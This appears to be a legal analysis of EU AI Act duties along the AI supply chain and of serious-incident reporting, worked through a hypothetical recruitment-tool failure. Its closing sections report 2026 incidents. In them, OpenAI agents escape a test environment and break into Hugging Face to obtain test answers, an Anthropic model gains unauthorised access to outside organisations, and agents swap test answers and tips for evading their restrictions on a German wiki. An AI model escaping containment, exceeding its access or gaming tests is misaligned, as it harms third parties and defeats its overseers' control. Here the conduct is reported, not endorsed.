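Providers have another reason to exclude high-risk uses. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to the legal newsletter datalawgy (2026), in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses has itself made a high-risk system. Excluding those uses therefore keeps the provider outside the high-risk rules and releases it from having to help anyone who ignores the exclusion.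 Most providers of general-purpose assistants will probably exclude them.

Under the same draft, an exclusion in the terms of service does not suffice if the company's marketing or examples promote the excluded use. For example, a vendor whose terms ban use in recruitment would remain responsible if its home page showed a CV-ranking demonstration. The draft applies this test to the classification of systems, not to the escape clause, but it would be odd if an exclusion too weak for classification were enough for the escape clause. Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle where an exclusion has to appear, or whether the company must support it with technical barriers.

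The clause also cannot sensibly apply to a system that was high-risk from the start. The Dutch company's recruitment tool is already high-risk, so the company cannot declare that the tool must never become high-risk. If the Belgian employer modifies the tool and becomes its provider, the Dutch company has to hand over the documentation and disclose the known faults.

Article 25(4) has no clause that lets a supplier rule out high-risk use. A company that has ruled it out under Article 25(2) may therefore still owe a written agreement under Article 25(4) if its system becomes a component of another company's high-risk product. Schnurr finds the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) as well, unless their conduct shows that they knew of it and accepted it. The proposal would suit large suppliers, and Apple, Booking.com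 and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series of papers support or input, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions. The proposal would also protect the operator of a search engine or weather service that an AI agent consults during a high-risk task.

The escape clause thus removes most of the duty to help for general-purpose assistants, the systems a new provider knows least about when it takes them over. The duty still applies to companies that knowingly sell into recruitment, medicine or credit scoring. If an employer builds a CV tool on an assistant whose maker has forbidden this, the employer takes on all the provider's duties and has no right to help under Article 25(2). It would do better to choose a supplier that accepts the use and will sign an agreement.

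### When changing a model makes a company its provider

The provider of a model has separate duties from the provider of a system. The model provider's duties already apply, and they include documenting how the model was made and giving information to companies that build on it. On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who has these duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes, but the Commission uses them when it enforces the Act.

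Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

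Very few recruitment companies will come near this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴. Retraining the model on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. Even a company that exceeded it would be responsible only for its modification, not for the whole model.

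The test measures the effort put into retraining, but even a small amount can do a great deal of harm. A firm could use a few thousand examples to teach a model to reject foreign diplomas and remain far below the threshold. The firm would still have to deal with the failure, because it would be the provider of the recruitment system built on the model. The original maker would remain the provider of the model, even though the firm's training caused the fault.

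Under the guidelines, if a model's maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the second company counts as the model's provider. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model, for example, does not cover use in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A Dutch company that built a product on the model would probably be breaking the licence, and as the provider it would also have to document how Tencent trained the model.

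This rule stops a model from circulating in Europe without anyone responsible for it. It does little to help incident response, because the company that inherits the duties has neither the training records nor a supplier willing to discuss the fault. It may mainly discourage companies from using such models.

### The recruitment tool

In the Belgian case, the Dutch company is the provider from the beginning, so Article 25(1) is not needed to make it one. The Belgian employer stays a deployer as long as it uses the tool as sold.

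When the tool starts rejecting applicants with foreign diplomas, the Dutch company therefore has the duty to correct it, even though it cannot repair the model. It can meet this duty by switching to another model or withdrawing the tool. Whether it can also find out what happened depends on its written agreement with the US company. A useful agreement would require the US company to give notice before each update and access to the old version for comparison.

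If the Dutch company had licensed a finished chat assistant from the US company instead of a bare model, it could have become the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. The US company would then owe it help under Article 25(2), unless the US company had ruled out high-risk use. The Belgian applicants would see no difference between the two arrangements, but the difference could determine whether the Dutch company has a legal right to be told about known faults.

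### When the vendor swaps the model

One of Schnurr's harder cases resembles the overnight update. The vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider, but must assess the tool again as if it were a new product if the change is substantial.

Whether the change is substantial depends on the original assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they are sold, if the provider planned and documented the changes beforehand. A vendor might similarly write into its assessment that it will replace the model from time to time. It cannot assess a model that does not exist yet, but it could commit to a fixed set of tests that every replacement must pass, including a comparison of candidates with foreign and domestic diplomas.

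In the Belgian case, the change came from the US company rather than the vendor. Article 25(1) applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, but it probably does not make the US company the provider of the Dutch tool. The US company changed its own product and may not have known about the tool. If the change made it the tool's provider, it would also become the provider of every other high-risk system built on its model at once. But if the Dutch company remains the provider, it has to reassess a modification that it has not noticed. Pinning a version, where the supplier offers it, is therefore a way to comply with the law as well as a technical precaution.

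The same uncertainty affects older tools. A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules as long as its design stays the same, but the Act does not specify whether a new model from an upstream supplier counts as a design change. If it does, a model update in California could bring a Dutch tool under those rules.

Ten small updates may change a tool as much as one large one. Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether minor changes add up to a substantial one, but acknowledges that this would mean more work for providers.

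### When HR staff use a general assistant

A company licenses a general AI assistant for all its employees. HR staff begin to summarise CVs with it, although nobody decided to use it for recruitment. Some also ask it to compare candidates by skills, experience and degrees, but staff still decide whom to interview. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system.

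If the threshold is low, thousands of employers could become providers because of what a few employees typed into a chatbot. They would need a conformity assessment for a product they did not build and might not know their staff were using this way. If the threshold is high, an employer could run much of its recruitment through a chatbot without anyone having the provider's duties.

According to datalawgy, the draft guidelines on classification say that a system that only prepares material for a human decision can fall outside the high-risk category if it has very little influence on the outcome. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using automated processing to evaluate their personal characteristics. A plain summary of one CV might qualify for the exception, but a table that ranks six candidates by suitability probably would not. Having a person make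 the final decision does not by itself change the classification.

An employer could reduce the uncertainty with a written rule that staff may use the assistant to shorten documents but not to compare applicants. The rule would show that the employer had not adopted the high-risk purpose, provided someone checks that staff follow it. An employer that circulates a sample prompt for ranking candidates has adopted that purpose, regardless of its contract with the vendor.

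### Four hospital systems in a chain

Schnurr's hospital uses four AI systems from four vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on the anaesthetic dose. The third monitors patients on the ward and sounds alarms earlier for those with a high estimated risk. The fourth uses the ward system's results to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

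The first vendor recalibrates its risk estimate on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this kind of update in its assessment, so the change is not substantial. But the vendors of the anaesthesia and ward systems had tested their products with the old estimates. The ward system, though unchanged, may now sound its alarm too late for some patients.

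Nothing in this sequence makes any company a new provider. The ward system's vendor is responsible for a product it did not change, and the first vendor has improved its own. The duty to share information may not help either. If the hospital connected the systems itself, the vendors probably have no contracts with one another, and on Schnurr's reading of Article 25(4) they would then have no duty to share information with one another.

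The draft guidelines provide for assessing connected systems as a whole to determine whether they are high-risk, and the law firm Arthur Cox reports that this extends to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. They don't settle who the combined system's provider is. The hospital is the obvious candidate, since it joined the parts together and has a contract with every vendor, but it may lack the expertise to test the combination. Until the law is clearer, the hospital could at least require every vendor to announce recalibrations in advance, and could check the alarms on past patient data before accepting each one.

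The basic rule could change for hospitals, because the Commission may limit several of the Act's obligations, including those in Article 25, in areas where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission is to specify those areas by August 2027.

### The missing guidelines

The Commission has promised to answer many of these questions. *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (MLex, 2025) reported that guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain would come during 2026. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them alongside separate guidelines on substantial modification. There was no sign of the value-chain guidelines by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers developments up to late November, reports a consultation on a template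 for assessing effects on fundamental rights but does not mention the value-chain guidelines.

Companies that sell or use recruitment tools have a year before the high-risk rules apply to them, and supply contracts signed now may still be in force then. A Dutch company negotiating with a US model provider this winter has to guess what Article 25(4) will require. It can reasonably ask for notice of updates, disclosure of known faults and help with investigations, since it would need all three after a failure even if the guidelines require less.

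## Who must report a serious incident in the EU, to whom and by when?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has the main duty to report a serious incident. It must normally report within 15 days at most to the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises AI systems) of the country where the incident happened. The deployer must tell the provider about the incident, or report it to the authority itself if it cannot reach the provider. In the Belgian case, the employer would tell the Dutch company, which would report to a Belgian authority. The US company has no role in this process, although the makers of the most capable models have a separate duty to report.

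As of December 2026, these duties almost certainly bind nobody in practice. They would apply to a recruitment tool launched in 2028.

### What the employer has to do

*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires a deployer to monitor a high-risk system as the provider's instructions describe. If the deployer has reason to suspect that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend the system and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It does not need proof that anyone has been harmed.

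A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

The people who oversee the system must have the competence and authority to do so. An employer whose recruiters need a director's signature to switch off the tool would have trouble meeting that requirement. The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. If the tool runs on the Dutch company's servers, the employer may control very few of the logs.

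### What the provider has to do

*Article 20*, also in the European Commission's text, requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, importers and its authorised representative. In the Dutch company's case, the deployers include every other employer that uses the tool, some of which may be rejecting applicants for the same reason without noticing. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

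*Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to report serious incidents. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities, and the draft guidance would give it no more than 24 hours to respond to them.

During its investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The draft gives software updates, configuration changes and edited log files as examples. The rule could conflict with the duty to correct the fault immediately. The Dutch company can avoid this conflict by disabling the tool, saving a copy of its instructions and logs, and telling the authority before it changes anything. But the rule binds only the provider of the system, so the US company could retire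 the old version of its model during the investigation without breaking Article 73.

None of these three articles requires anyone to tell the US company that its model may have caused the problem. Article 20's list of companies that a provider must warn does not include suppliers. The Dutch company would presumably complain to its supplier anyway, but a provider that switched to another model without complaining could leave the original supplier and its other customers unaware of the fault.

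The employer must tell applicants that a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but these articles do not require it to tell them that the system failed.

### Is a rejected job application a serious incident?

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
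- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights

Discrimination in recruitment comes under the last item, which has no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it would cover a single discriminatory rejection. In its draft, the Commission proposes a narrower reading, under which providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Its first example of such a breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

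The country on a diploma is neither of these. But EU law also forbids seemingly neutral hiring practices that put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without good reason, and a tool that rejects everyone with a foreign diploma very probably does that. The Dutch company would therefore be unwise to use the difference as a reason not to report.

The draft does not give a number for "large scale". Sixty rejected applicants at one employer might not qualify, but the same fault at 200 employers surely would. The Belgian employer cannot know how many others have the problem, so it should pass on what it has found and let the Dutch company work out how many are affected.

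Indirect harm also counts, so it makes no difference that a recruiter formally takes the final decision. The draft gives the example of an employer that considers only applications that passed the tool's first check.

### How long the provider has

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement (broadly, a breach that harms people in several member states), or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware of it |
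| A death | 10 days after becoming aware of it |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |

These limits are maximums, and a provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. If the facts are still incomplete, the provider can send a first report and complete it later.

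The duty to report depends on the link between the AI system and the harm. If the Dutch company can see that its own tool probably excluded the applicants, it has to report, even if it does not yet know that an overnight update in California was behind the rejections. It can look for the reason afterwards.

Each time limit starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The Dutch company's time limit could therefore start when the employer learns of the incident, even if nobody has told the Dutch company. More likely, the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The draft guidance does not settle this. Its main explanation of the limits mentions only the provider's awareness, but a passage on critical infrastructure refers to "the provider/deployer".

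### If the provider does not answer

If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with the necessary adjustments. Under the draft, a provider that has not answered within 24 hours would count as unreachable. An employer that called at 5 p.m. on Friday and got no answer could therefore become responsible for the report at 5 p.m. on Saturday.

The draft has only this one criterion, followed by a blank for others. It does not specify whether an automatic acknowledgement or a help desk's promise to look into the matter counts as an answer. An employer that receives either should probably prepare the report anyway, because an authority is unlikely to object to hearing about the same incident twice.

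Read literally, the fallback also requires the employer to investigate and correct the system. The employer can keep the tool switched off and hand over its records, but it cannot test software that it can reach only through the provider's website. Under the fallback, an authority therefore learns of the incident, but nobody gains the means to repair the fault.

### Do these duties apply yet?

Articles 20 and 26 do not apply yet, because they are in the sections of Chapter III of the Act that lawmakers postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

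It is harder to say when Article 73 starts to apply, because it is in Chapter IX. The amended rule on dates, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* reproduces, makes the Act apply from 2 August 2026 with some exceptions, and Chapter IX is not one of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the amendments, also treats that date as the start for everything lawmakers did not postpone.

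Published dates for Article 73 differ as a result. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while *Article 26* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates, so the site does not seem to be simply out of date. However, the *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, give December 2027 and August 2028 for the reporting duty too.

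The central bank is probably right about the effect, although the website describes the wording correctly. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Every recruitment tool now on sale in the EU also falls under Article 111(2), the exemption for tools already on the market. As the EU reworded it in July, it exempts the companies involved from the whole Act, including Article 73, except for the rules on prohibited practices.

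If the Dutch company launched its tool in 2026 and did not change its design, it would therefore have no duty under Article 73 to report a failure in 2028, and the Belgian employer would have none under Article 26. But the Act leaves open whether a new upstream model counts as a design change. If it does, the update that broke the tool could also oblige the Dutch company to report the failure.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The final version had still not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), after the amendments of July 2026. Latvijas Banka's page, which also takes account of the amendments, still lists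 the guidance as a draft. The draft has blanks where examples should go and a sentence about certification bodies that breaks off in the middle. The two 24-hour rules are therefore only proposals, but a company writing its procedures now has little other guidance.

### The Belgian case, day by day

Suppose the Dutch company launches its tool in January 2028, so that all the rules apply, and the US company updates the model on the night before Monday 6 March.

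| Date | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | The tool starts rejecting applicants with foreign diplomas. | Nothing yet, because nobody has noticed. |
| Monday 13 March | A recruiter sees that the shortlists are oddly uniform. | The employer suspends the tool and warns the Dutch company and the Belgian authority of a possible risk. |
| Tuesday 14 March, 3 p.m. | The employer checks its records and finds that the tool has rejected all 60 applicants with foreign diplomas. | The employer has identified a serious incident. Under the draft, it has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to inform the Dutch company. |
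| Wednesday 15 March, 3 p.m. | The employer calls the Dutch company and sends its figures. | The Dutch company disables or corrects the tool and warns its other customers. |
| Thursday 16 March | The Dutch company runs pairs of invented CVs and confirms that the tool marks down foreign diplomas. | It reports to the Belgian authority immediately and continues its investigation. |
| Thursday 23 March | Seven days have passed since the report. | The authority must have taken appropriate measures by now. |

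The Dutch company could argue that the 15-day limit runs from Wednesday's call, which would make Thursday 30 March the last day to report. An authority might count from the employer's discovery on Tuesday, or from Monday's warning if it contained enough detail. The deadline would then be a day or two earlier, but this would make no practical difference because the company has to report as soon as it sees a probable link.

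The employer may have more trouble finding the right authority. Member states had to designate at least one market surveillance authority by August 2025. But the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more were awaiting final national decisions. Belgium and the Netherlands were not among the eight, though neither is likely to need a contact point for a recruitment incident before December 2027.

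The Belgian authority must pass the report to the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body, because the incident concerns discrimination. It must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it takes action itself.

### When the applicants live in several countries

The 2-day limit applies to a serious incident that is also a widespread infringement. An infringement apparently counts as widespread if it meets either of two tests in the Act. The first is harm to the collective interests of people living in at least two member states other than the one where the infringement began or took place, or where the provider is. The second is the same practice by the same operator in at least three member states at once.

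The first test depends on where the affected people live, so a single employer can meet it. People with foreign diplomas who apply for jobs in Belgium often live in other countries. If some of the 60 live in France and others in Germany, the Dutch company may have only two days to report. Thursday's report would then be on time if the two days ran from Tuesday's discovery or Wednesday's call, but a day late if they ran from Monday's warning. The employer should therefore include the applicants' countries of residence, but not their names, in its first message.

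It is unclear whether job applicants have a "collective interest" in this sense. The draft describes it as an interest that a group of people share, which fits the applicants, but its examples are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. The safest course for the Dutch company is to send an incomplete report within two days and add to it later.

If employers in France and Germany also use the tool, the Dutch company has to report to the authorities of all three countries. Nothing in Article 73 allows it to send a single report to the Dutch authority instead. When a provider does not know exactly where an incident happened, the draft treats the deployer's place of business as the location.

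### When the US company sells the tool itself

The July 2026 amendments redirected some reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the new Article 75(1a), a provider reports to the AI Office if the office supervises its high-risk system. The office supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model it runs on. It also supervises systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

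When a system's model and product come from the same group, serious incidents are generally reported to the AI Office. However, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Recruitment is not one of these exceptions, so if the US company sold the tool under its own name, it would report to the AI Office within the same time limits.

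The AI Office must then promptly inform the market surveillance authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. For a US company with a representative in Dublin, this is the Irish authority. Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to inform the Belgian authority, even though the employer and the vacancies are in Belgium.

The Belgian authority would probably still hear about the failure from the employer. Deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision, so the employer would notify the Belgian authority under Article 26(5). If it did not, that authority might not hear of the case until the AI Office planned to restrict or withdraw the tool in Belgium, since the Office must notify it before doing so. It would be simpler to also send every report to the country where the harm happened, and the Commission could propose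 this without changing who supervises the provider.

The recipient depends on corporate ownership. If the US company bought the Dutch company, the Dutch company would report to the AI Office from then on, even if its product stayed the same. After the purchase, a missed report could also lead to a larger fine. The AI Office can fine a company for breaking any provision of the Act, up to the same maximum as for a breach of the duties to help in Article 25. The Act's list of breaches that carry this fine at national level does not include Article 73, so the penalty for an independent Dutch company would depend largely on national law.

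### When several systems cause the harm

The draft guidance describes incidents in which one system, from one provider, causes the harm. Its test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction. This approach suits the Belgian tool but is awkward when several systems work together.

Suppose the employer also uses an AI agent from a second vendor, which reads the CV tool's scores and invites everyone above 70 to an interview. After the update, applicants with foreign diplomas who used to score 72 get 69. They would have been interviewed if their scores hadn't dropped or if the agent's cut-off had been lower, so on a simple reading both systems caused the harm. Yet neither vendor has an obvious malfunction to report. A three-point shift may be within the accuracy that the Dutch company promised in its documentation, and the agent did what the employer set it to do.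 Only the employer can see the combined result, and the Act requires it to inform "the provider", as if there were only one.

The draft partly addresses this, because it accepts indirect causes and counts unexpected behaviour as an incident even if nothing is broken. The employer could therefore notify both vendors, and each could send the authority an incomplete report about its own product. The authority would then have most of the facts, but nobody would be assigned to test the two systems together, which is the only way to reproduce the fault.

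One faulty model can also affect many systems. If 50 recruitment tools use the US company's model, the update could lead to 50 separate reports, filed in whichever countries the harm happened. Some providers might send no report because they see too few rejections to regard the problem as large-scale. The test for the same practice in three countries would not apply, because it requires the same operator and each tool has a different one.

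The Commission is the most likely to notice that several incidents involve the same model, because national authorities must notify it of every serious incident, but it can do so only if the reports identify the model. The draft says reporting is partly meant to reveal harmful patterns early, so the final version should ask every provider to name the underlying model and its version in the first report.

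### Reports under other laws

For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while the medical device rules cover deaths and injuries. The draft divides reports by financial companies in a similar way. A bank whose credit-scoring model turns down applicants from minority neighbourhoods would report the discrimination under the AI Act. If the same model stopped working and caused a major IT incident, the bank would report it under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Operators of critical infrastructure have their own reporting rules, some with a first deadline of 24 hours.

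The draft is already out of date on machinery. It lists machinery among the products whose makers report under Article 73, but the July amendments moved machinery to separate legislation. The Commission must write equivalent duties into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Data protection law separately requires a company to report a personal data breach to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. A breach means that someone has lost, altered or exposed personal data, so an unfair rejection is not a breach in itself. If the Belgian employer sent 60 complete CVs to the wrong company while trying to explain the fault, it would have a second incident to report, to a different authority and with a shorter deadline.

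## What must the maker of the model itself report?

The US company in the Belgian case has its own duties under the EU AI Act because it supplies a general-purpose model on the EU market. It must document the model for companies that build on it, such as the Dutch firm. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act does not clearly require it to warn the employers, banks and hospitals that rely on the model.

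These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the reporting rules for high-risk systems bind almost nobody yet. If the recruitment tool failed this winter, the US company might therefore be the only one of the three with a duty to report under the Act, even though it is the least likely to know what happened in Belgium.

### Documentation for companies that build on the model

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires a model provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes how the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enough information to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may protect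 its trade secrets.

The Dutch company is entitled to the second set. Because the Belgian employer only uses the finished tool, it has no such right and depends on the Dutch company to pass on whatever matters for recruitment.

The provider must keep the documents up to date. If the documents omit the model's new treatment of foreign diplomas after a bad update, the Dutch company could argue that they no longer give a good understanding of the model's limitations. That argument seems sound, but it would not produce a timely warning. The provider cannot document a fault it hasn't noticed, and Article 53 neither sets a deadline for revising the documents nor requires the provider to notify anyone of a revision. A provider that adds a line to a web page three weeks after the update has arguably complied.

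Makers of openly licensed models with published weights do not have to prepare either set of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. A recruitment firm that downloads a small open model may therefore get no documentation under Article 53, even if it later needs a written agreement with the maker under Article 25(4).

### Which model providers must report incidents

*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must test their models, reduce the systemic risks they find and protect the models against cyberattacks. They must also track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no other deadline.

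The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example above took about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. Unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk anyway, the model's maker would not have to report anything, even if a recruitment tool built on it failed badly. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these providers assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. They also mentioned estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

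If the US company's model has systemic risk, the company could now have to report the Belgian failure, because discrimination in recruitment can count as a serious incident. Article 55 does not limit incident reports by scale, though the company might argue that its extra duties concern much larger dangers than one employer's shortlists. If it had heard of only one employer's complaint, it would also have some reason to doubt that its model was involved.

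### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Providers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security Chapter sets deadlines in days for "without undue delay", and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them.

| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
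| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the provider doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years.

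The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. A company that does not sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. A European customer of Alibaba therefore cannot rely on the Code's 15-day reporting deadline.

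The Code also partly addresses the provider's ignorance of what happens downstream. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give downstream developers, users and other people a clear way to report incidents. The Dutch company, or even the Belgian employer, could use that channel to send dates, the model version and some anonymised examples. That would make it hard for the US company to claim later that it didn't know its model was involved.

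### What the AI Office can do with a report

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could receive reports but could not enforce the duty to submit them. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission can also order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

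The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can impose it on a provider that breaks the rules on models, refuses corrective measures or supplies incomplete information. A provider therefore risks a fine if it sends a short report on time but leaves out what the Office needs to know.

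The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people. The Code's drafting chairs had recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100. If one model update caused 50 recruitment tools to fail, a unit of that size could probably investigate the update but could hardly help 50 companies and their customers respond.

### Does anyone have to warn the deployers?

Article 55 requires model providers to give information to authorities, and Article 53 requires them to give documents to companies that build on the model. Neither article requires a provider to tell a deployer that something has gone wrong. Under the Code, downstream companies can send complaints to the provider, but the provider's own reports go to the authorities.

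One of the Code's recitals, which explain the purpose of its commitments, comes closest to requiring a provider to send a warning. It recognises the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream companies, and adds that this "may involve" agreements to share information. A customer could cite the recital when negotiating a contract, but it does not oblige the provider to warn anyone.

The AI Office could warn people itself. Article 55 does not require it to, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect the information it receives, including trade secrets. Those rules would probably allow the Office to warn that a particular model version discriminates against people with foreign diplomas, if it left out the details of how the provider trained the model. But the warning would come after the provider had noticed and reported the fault and the Office had decided what it could publish.

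A US company required to warn every deployer directly would have difficulty doing so, because it cannot easily identify its customers' customers. Deployers would soon stop reading frequent alerts about minor faults, and an early public warning about a security flaw could help attackers. A duty to warn direct customers, who would then warn theirs, avoids most of these problems.

Deployers would still have to investigate their own systems after a warning. IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, on a security incident that reached OpenAI through its software suppliers, argues that a supplier can describe what happened in its own environment, but the deployer must document what happened in the deployer's. The Belgian employer would know what to look for after a notice about foreign diplomas, but it would have to check its own applications to learn that the tool had rejected 60 people.

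### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 tested the reporting duty. In both, OpenAI was using its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), so the incidents show how a provider reports when no downstream company is involved.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, dates the attack to 11–13 July and adds that OpenAI did not notice it for days.

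Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI also reported the break-in to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms this but doesn't give a date. The date matters because the Code sets a five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks. If OpenAI first connected its models to the attack through Hugging Face's notice, the limit would have expired at the earliest on 21 July, the day of its public announcement. If it knew before the notice, the deadline was earlier. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned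 of it from a corporate blog".

The report did not settle the matter. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews story that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the break-in, and Anthropic because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information on subjects including security and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

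### A German wiki full of test answers

The second incident began in the spring, when OpenAI's agents started posting on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left roughly 18,000 messages over about two months. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and tips for getting round their restrictions, according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

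One of the wiki's administrators had to clean up. Hesse (2026) reports in *OpenAI reagiert auf „Wiki Incident“ und kündigt neue KI-Regeln an* that the agents at times created around 400 pages a day, while the administrator deleted about 100.

Independent researchers made the incident public on Friday 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

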